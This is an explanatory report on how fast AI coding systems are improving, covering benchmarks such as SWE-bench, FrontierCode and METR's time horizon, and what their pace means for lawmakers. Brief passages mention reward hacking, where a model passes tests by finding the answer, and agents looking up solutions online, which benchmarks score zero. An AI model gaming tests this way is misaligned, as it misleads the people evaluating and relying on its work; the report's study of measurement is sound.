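# How fast AI code generation is improving and what that implies for policy

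## AI that writes code and why its pace matters to lawmakers

AI code generation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to write, change and repair computer programs. In 2021 it mostly meant finishing a line or a short function that a programmer had begun. By late 2026 several companies were selling systems that take a description of a fault or a wanted feature, work through existing code for hours or days, and return a finished change. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of 48 publications, reports that people used to ask whether a model could complete a line and now ask whether a system can deliver a working change that a person can review. People now cite the speed of this shift in arguments about AI law because rules take a long time to make and a fast-growing ability may outpace them.

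### From predicting text to fixing a bug

All of these systems use a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The model handles text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Source code is also text, and the public internet holds an enormous amount of it, so a model that can continue an English sentence can also continue a Python function. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text, as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

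Autocomplete is the simplest use of a model that writes code. As the programmer types, the model proposes the next few lines, which the programmer keeps or deletes. The code doesn't run until the programmer runs it. A coding agent puts the same kind of model in a loop where it reads files, writes code, runs it, checks the result and continues. Shivam's *AI in 2026* describes an agent that examines a codebase, identifies an error, writes a fix and runs tests.

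Suppose a subscription service crashes whenever it tries to renew a customer who joined on 29 February 2028. A programmer passes the complaint to an agent. The agent searches the files for the renewal code and finds a line that adds one to the year, which gives 29 February 2029, a date that does not exist. It writes a small test for this case, runs it and gets the same crash, which confirms the cause. Its first repair adds 365 days instead of one year. The new test passes, but one of the service's older tests fails. Because 2028 has 366 days, a customer who joined on 10 January 2028 now renews on 9 January 2029. The error message goes back into the model's input. The agent restores the original line, adds an exception that moves 29 February to 28 February, and runs all the tests again. They pass, and the agent submits the change for a person to review.

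Autocomplete could have produced either repair. It had no way to find out that the first one was wrong.

The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. When the model writes a command, the harness opens the file or runs the test and feeds the result back. Bengio and colleagues call this software "scaffolding". The harness also handles the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, which a long job soon exceeds. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an experimental mechanism that lets the GPT-6 Astra model keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search the earlier stretches. A coding score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a better harness can raise the score without any change to the model.

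### Why code improved faster than most skills

A computer can check a program by running it, whereas a person has to read an essay or a piece of legal advice to judge it, and two readers may disagree. This makes code unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a variety with "verifiable rewards", which developers use for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. In the simplest version, the developer collects programming problems that come with tests and has the model attempt each problem many times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats. No human grades the attempts, so the amount of practice depends mainly on computing power and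 the supply of problems.

According to Alenezi's review, OpenAI's original Codex model of 2021 (a namesake of today's agent) solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, when it had one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 70.2% of them. The model could often produce a correct answer, but not reliably, and an automatic test could easily identify the correct ones. Training on test results is meant to make the model produce correct answers more reliably. Consistent with this, Bengio and colleagues list mathematics, where answers can also be checked, alongside coding among the areas of greatest recent improvement.

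Tests miss a good deal, though. In the subscription example, every test passes whether the customer renews on 28 February or on 1 March. The right date depends on the company's contracts, and nobody wrote a test for it. The tests also don't show whether the next programmer will understand the exception, whether the design will still work once the company adds monthly plans, or whether a change has created a security vulnerability. A model can also pass by finding the answer instead of working it out, which researchers call reward hacking. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* looks for such attempts and scores them zero even when the tests pass.

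A claim that AI can do some percentage of software work is meaningless unless one knows which tasks were tested. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and one model's scores can vary widely between them. Claude Fable 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, scores 56.3% on the software engineering benchmark FrontierSWE v2 and 32.4% on another, FrontierCode 2.0, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from real companies, where they have to follow unwritten house conventions. It reports 38.8% for Fable 5.1, the best result among the eight combinations of model and harness (the software that runs the model as an agent), but the test has only ten tasks, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

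Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the results to tell them apart. *SvelteBench Visualization*, the results page of a small test of code for a web-page framework, shows 31 models tied at 100%. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's newest models, ranks 71st there with 93.3%, behind several of its predecessors. Yet it came second for front-end coding, the same general kind of work, in the blind user votes that IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported in November. When scores are this high, the ranking is mostly noise. A saturated benchmark can therefore make progress appear to have stopped while models are still improving.

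### From Codex to the agents of late 2026

The Codex model of 2021 wrote short, isolated functions. When researchers built a test from 2,294 real reports of software problems, the best model solved about 2% of them, according to Alenezi. Agents released in 2025 closed much of the gap between exercises and real work. Anthropic's Claude Code came out in February and, according to ITPro, OpenAI's Codex agent followed in May. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, a programmer's chronicle of the field, places the turning point in November 2025, when two modest model upgrades, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, made these agents reliable enough for daily use. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, another test built from real software projects, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the releases of Claude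 Fable 5.2 on November 9, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and Gemini 4 Neon on November 18.

Which of these models leads depends on who runs the test. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%, but the table predates GPT-6.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven professional fields but calls it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 has the better claim to lead in coding as of the end of November, and it also ranks first in the user vote on front-end work.

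Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that its model Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop, after one engineer asked for it. The model reportedly started from an empty folder and coordinated over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days. This is a company's account of its own product, and one success is little evidence of how often such projects fail. Even so, an expert judgement from early 2026 needed revising within the year. In February, Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, wrote that most experts agreed AI could not independently carry out projects lasting several days.

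### What a doubling time means

Percentages on a benchmark stop at 100, so they are a poor way to express steady growth. Task length has no such ceiling. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore measures a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. Growth in such a quantity is usually given as a doubling time, the time in which it doubles. If the doubling time is *d* months and stays constant, then over *t* months the quantity grows by a factor of

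2^(*t*/*d*)

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of about seven months for the software tasks that AI agents can complete. Over a year that gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times. With a doubling time of 3.6 months the same year gives 2^(12/3.6), or about 10 times. The gap between the two widens quickly:

| Elapsed time | Growth if *d* = 7 months | Growth if *d* = 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
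| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | 10.8 times | 102 times |

Halving the doubling time, *d*, squares the growth factor over a given period, so a disagreement of a few months in *d* matters. The formula projects a past rate forward without explaining why growth should continue, and it holds only while *d* stays constant. It also applies only to the measured quantity, so a tenfold increase in task length does not imply a tenfold increase in economic value or harm.

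### Three routes to public concern

Coding ability matters to lawmakers in three ways, most clearly through its use in cyberattack and defence. Finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as finding any other bug, and the finder can repair the flaw or exploit it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser in tests, and that OpenAI restricted the model to approved security customers. Anthropic handles the same problem by selling one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more. The companies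 currently decide for themselves which customers qualify for the restricted models.

AI research automation, the share of AI development done by AI itself, is harder to observe from outside. Much of this development consists of writing code to prepare data, set up experiments and analyse results. Better coding agents could therefore speed up the development of their successors, which would speed up the next round further, a process known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI rates its models on its own risk scale, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model to reach "high" for this ability. If self-improvement has a large effect, *d* in the formula above shrinks over time and a projection with a constant *d* comes out too low. Shortages of chips, energy or data would have the opposite effect.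 Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, a steady course and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

Jobs and software quality affect far more people, and the evidence on them is the most mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite some studies in which programmers were 20–30% faster on certain tasks with AI assistance, but Alenezi's review found conflicting evidence on whether AI improves productivity at all. Alenezi also notes that the share of developers who use AI tools rose from about 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while their trust in the output fell. That output may end up in payment systems and hospitals. Bengio and colleagues found no overall effect on employment by the end of 2025, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

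The three routes operate on different timescales. A model that finds security flaws matters as soon as somebody can use it, whereas a change in how firms hire may take years to show up in statistics. Lawmakers therefore cannot use a single figure for the pace of AI coding to time every kind of rule.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in ineffective rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed in the meantime. A doubling time seems to help because it lets governments estimate how much AI systems will improve during a delay. Suppose a rule takes effect 18 months after the decision to make it. By then, systems would handle tasks about six times or 32 times as long as those they could handle when the rule was drafted, depending on which doubling time in the table above is used. Whether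 this is a reason to start sooner depends on how well the measured tasks represent real work, how closely real work tracks the harms in question, and whether a rule written today would still fit when it took effect.

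## SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs

Before SWE-bench appeared in October 2023 (SWE stands for software engineering), researchers mostly tested coding models on short, self-contained exercises. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 such exercises written by hand for OpenAI's first Codex model. Each exercise gives the opening line of a function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. In one, the function must add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and Codex had a 17% chance of solving it on a single attempt. A program grades the answer with unit tests, which run the function on known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. The team wrote new exercises because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, the website where programmers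 store and share code, and the site already held solutions to many older problems.

### How the number of tries changes a score

The same model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next, because the software picks each token partly at random. Chen and colleagues therefore scored HumanEval with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. For each problem they generated *n* attempts, counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated

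pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible picks of *k* attempts that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average pass@*k* over all the problems.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 of them pass. For *k* = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For *k* = 5 there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, of which 21 contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The model and its ten attempts are the same in both cases. (The obvious shortcut, 1 − 0.7^5, gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.)

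A high score from many attempts is useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer among them. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Codex further on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when unit tests picked the best of 100. It solved 44.5% when the software instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. A programmer who asks for a new function usually has no finished tests for it, so 37.7% and 44.5% are closer to the success rate they would get.

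### From GitHub issues to hidden tests

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) objected that a few lines of code can solve most HumanEval problems, whereas fixing a real bug can mean searching through thousands of files. They took their tasks from work that programmers had already finished on GitHub. There, users of an open-source project (one whose code anyone can read) report bugs or request features in "issues". A programmer responds to an issue with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers review and, if they approve, merge into the main version.

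The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without the programmer's fix and kept only the cases in which the fix made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It isn't given the programmer's fix or the tests used for grading. The grading software applies the model's change, then runs the tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, along with a median of 51 others that check whether everything else still works. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the project has about 438,000 lines of code, of which the programmer's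 fix changed 33, so much of the work is finding the lines to change.

The best model of 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its change in one attempt without running any code. At one common setting, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the correct files, it solved 4.8%. Part of the later rise in scores must therefore come from harnesses that let a model work as an agent, searching the code and running it, though Claude 2 failed over 90% of the tasks even with the right files.

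### The Verified subset and the climb to 80%

Some of the 2,294 tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests so specific that correct fixes failed them, issue descriptions that could reasonably be read several ways when the tests accepted only one, and tests that failed because of the operating system or Python version. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. It published these as SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies made the score a standard part of their model launches.

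According to METR (2026), the best models of early 2025 solved 40–52% of the Verified tasks. OpenAI's February 2026 article puts the record at 80.9%, up from 74.9% about six months earlier. These figures are not fully comparable with each other or with earlier ones. The 1.96% from 2023 was measured on the full set, including the unfair tasks, with a model that had no agent loop. Harnesses also kept changing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs 484 of the 500 tasks itself, significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026 (*SWE-bench Verified*). That same month, the official SWE-bench leaderboard re-ran the current models with the same simple agent (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Its results are therefore easier to compare, and they were not reported by the companies themselves.

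### OpenAI's audits of Verified and Pro

By February 2026 progress on Verified had slowed to about a point a month, and OpenAI asked whether the models or the tasks were responsible. At least six experienced engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, look for a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% the tests covered functionality that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a pull request that fixed three issues, but its description covers only one.

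The 59.4% applies only to the hardest quarter or so of the benchmark, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of all 500. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%, only about three points above 80.9%. That maximum would be lower if any of the 362 problems outside the audit were also flawed.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test problems or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned this parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of Django introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns for each. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix from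 the task's ID number alone, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 recalled a fix from a snippet of the description.

Jimenez and colleagues looked for this problem in 2023. They compared models' results on tasks from before and after the start of that year and found little difference for most models. That finding may not hold for newer models, because the tasks stayed public while companies trained on newer data. OpenAI's probing showed that all three models remembered some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. Contamination can also help models pass faulty tests, since one that remembers the original fix can satisfy a requirement that nobody could work out from the issue.

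OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test with longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI puts the broken share at about 30%.

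One model scored 80.3% even though about 30% of the tasks are broken. That score means about 587 passes, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 on the lower count of broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that accept an incomplete fix, which engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. On the rest, the model probably guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix. The score therefore contains errors in both directions, and nobody knows their net effect.

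OpenAI has a commercial interest in the tests it audited, because it sells coding models that compete on them. METR notes that Anthropic's models led on Verified for most of its history, and the 80.3% on Pro matches the score Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI also chose which Verified tasks to audit by looking at where its own model failed. But both findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, which had created Verified and endorsed Pro, and it named its own GPT-5.2 among the contaminated models. Anyone can check the faulty tests it published. Epoch AI, which does not sell coding models, also rates Verified as "Flawed". In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety ran Pro itself and reproduced the results OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. That is evidence that OpenAI reported its scores honestly, but not that the tasks are sound, because a broken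 task gives the same wrong result every time.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

Even sound tests miss much of what maintainers look for in a change, such as readable code. METR asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects (the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes covered 95 of the 500 Verified tasks and came from five models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between mid-2024 and September 2025. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for corrections, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

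Maintainers are not always consistent, so METR mixed 47 of the original human fixes in with the AI's. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, even though all of them were already part of the project. METR divided the AI's approval rates by 0.68 to adjust for this, so a model with 34% approval gets a score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The test-based scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some rejected changes broke other code or did not fix the bug, while others worked but were badly written. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the approval rate hardly rose, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality.

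METR's result is solid evidence about the level of the scores but weak evidence about how fast they are rising. The maintainers' approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that held the record when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, making it indistinguishable from zero. In the scikit-learn tasks, the approval rate rose faster than the test scores.

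The agents had one attempt each and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a pull request after review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models can't produce mergeable work. The newest model in the study predates the upgrades of November 2025, so the share for a late-2026 model could be well over half.

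METR and OpenAI disagree about how often correct work fails the tests. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks and found only one in which the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI found faulty tests in most of the tasks it audited. Much of the gap is probably because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model had failed to solve, which are more likely to have faulty tests.

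### The tests that replaced it

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, designed its benchmark FrontierCode around whether a project's maintainer would merge the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Cognition keeps the tasks private to limit contamination. For each task, the maintainer listed "blockers", which are faults that would stop a merge, and less serious quality criteria. A solution with any blocker scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted share of the points. Another AI model grades solutions on some of the quality criteria.

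The standard can be very strict. One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but the change would cause trouble if somebody later altered the function, and the maintainer had made this grounds for rejection. In June 2026 Opus 4.8 still had the best scores: 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

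These scores rose quickly. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Cognition as a customer, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest subset, up from around 10% for the previous Opus model. Cognition has also revised the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution on the internet, and Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

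Terminal-Bench tests how well agents complete coding tasks by typing commands. In June 2026 OpenAI reported 91.9% on version 2.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a setup in which several copies of the model work together. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares OpenAI's results for Claude models with those Anthropic got using a different harness. Claude Mythos 5 scores 84.3% in OpenAI's table and 88.0% in Anthropic's. Depending on which score is used, it is either well behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or tied with it.

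The latest scores on the successor tests come mostly from companies that sell coding models or agents:

| Benchmark | Score | Who ran it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra 57.9% (September 2026) | OpenAI, as InfoQ reports |
| FrontierCode 1.1, hardest 100 tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 54.6% (October 2026) | Cognition |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 32.4% (November 2026) | taken from Anthropic's results table |

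The Opus 5.5 figure comes from LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, which took it from Cognition's data file. Cognition ran the model in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. OpenAI also gave FrontierCode 2.0 results when it launched GPT-6.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that the cheaper Sol comes within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task.

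A good score on these newer tests doesn't guarantee that people will find a model useful. The newsletter thezvi collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and found most of them negative despite strong benchmark results. The media company Every, which tried the model on its own work, complained that it stopped too soon when asked to build something from start to finish. Other users praised it as a code reviewer. These are impressions, not measurements, but a test of small, well-defined fixes could easily miss a tendency to stop too soon.

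### What a rising score tells a legislator about speed

The faults described above cannot fully explain the rise in scores. The best result on SWE-bench went from under 2% to about 80% in 28 months. Even if maintainers would merge only half of the successful changes, the result would still be about 40%. Contamination cannot explain the whole rise either, because scores also rose on FrontierCode, whose tasks are private. A legislator can safely conclude that AI systems now fix many real bugs that they could not fix in 2023.

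The speed of that change is much harder to judge from a percentage. The record on Verified rose six points in six months, or one point a month, while the record on Pro rose 57 points in eight months, or about seven points a month. The two periods probably overlapped, and the same companies were competing on both tests. Verified scores were already close to the ceiling, while Pro was new and left plenty of room for improvement. Someone could therefore cite Verified to argue that progress is stalling, or Pro to argue that it is exploding.

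New versions of a benchmark cause the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and, in the OpenAI table that the software company Vellum reproduces, 37.3% on version 4.0. The second score is lower because version 4.0 is a harder test. A law that referred to "80% on a leading coding benchmark" would therefore change in meaning each time the benchmark was updated, and a law that named one version could end up tied to a test the field no longer uses.

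If maintainers' approval of AI-written code rises as fast as the test scores but from a lower starting point, the code will become good enough to merge later than the scores suggest, but progress will be no slower. METR's data on merges are too limited to rule out slower progress, so a legislator should treat the gap between approval and scores as a reason to doubt any precise date, not as evidence of a slowdown.

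SWE-bench scores are also weak evidence of how well a system handles longer work. In METR's sample, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and a system that improves from 40% to 80% on jobs of that size may still be unable to complete a week-long project. Tracking progress on longer work requires a measure of task length, such as METR's time horizon.

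## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures how long a task an AI model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would take. Estimating it requires tasks of many lengths. Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, set the standard success rate at 50%. METR chose length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step.

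The hours in a five-hour horizon describe how hard the task is, not how long the model works. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its results. The hours also refer to one connected piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

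### Timing people and fitting a curve

The version of the test METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are very short exercises, 157 come from a larger collection called HCAST, and five are machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI.

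METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five. If nobody attempted or finished a task, a METR researcher estimates the time.

Each model then attempts each task six to eight times inside a harness, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, along a curve with this formula:

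P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so *h* is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's software searches for the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

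Many of the tasks resemble one another, which could give one type of problem too much influence, so METR groups them into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To see how much the result depends on the particular tasks, METR repeats the calculation on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts, and reports the range of results as a confidence interval.

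### Claude Opus 4.5 as a worked example

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. For σ(*x*) to equal 0.8, *x* must be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. The distance between the two horizons is log₂ 289 − log₂ 27, or 3.42 doublings. So β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41, and the curve gives these predictions:

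| Length of task in human time | Predicted chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

In the top row, a model that completes half of all five-hour tasks would apparently reach 95% reliability only on tasks of about two minutes. For 99% reliability, the same formula gives about seven seconds.

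Neither number deserves much trust, because both depend mainly on the shape of the curve. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and fitting those few failures flattens the whole curve. In March 2026, a METR researcher tested the size of this effect by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones.

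The slope for a single model is also noisy. When the researcher left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, one slope shared by all models did better than a separate slope for each. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The failures on short tasks are real, though, and they are part of the reason the 80% figure is low.

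### From four minutes to more than 16 hours

METR has changed both the tasks and the calculation since 2025, so a model can have two or three different horizons, which the table lists in separate columns. METR published the figures in the first two columns side by side in January 2026. Most of the third column comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which rounded the values on METR's page in April.

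| Model | Suite of March 2025 | Version 1.1, January 2026 | Version 1.1 after the correction of March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| o1 (December 2024) | – | – | 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | – |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 min | 214 min | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | about 6 h |
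| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | – | 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | – | – | at least 16 h |

Version 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software, which had a smaller effect than the new tasks. However, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software.

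The March 2026 correction fixed a mistake in METR's software, which had penalized steep curves and so made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the 50% horizon was too long. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12. The error also lowered 80% horizons, so the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 was probably a little too short.

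The doubling time depends on the suite as well, and even more on the starting year:

| Models included | Suite of March 2025 | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes 196 days as seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The two suites' figures agree in the top row partly because version 1.1 reuses the old values for the oldest models. The 109 days in the bottom row is 3.6 months, the shorter of the two example doubling times in the first section. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, about 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

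Both suites show faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period. This is decent evidence of a speed-up on these tasks, but the exact rate is much less certain. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days between the two columns, mainly because METR changed its tasks. On the new tasks, the two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

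The March correction affects the estimated time horizons more than how fast they are growing. If it cut the newest horizon from late 2025 by the full 20% and left those from early 2024 unchanged, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93.

### Why the measure strains at the top

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. Most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and none in version 1.1 is longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

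Claude Opus 4.6 had already come close to that limit. Lee points out that its confidence interval runs from five to 66 hours. These are 3.7 doublings apart, so even at the 89-day rate the uncertainty about this model equals about 11 months of progress. Lee concludes that the model is clearly better than its predecessors but that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

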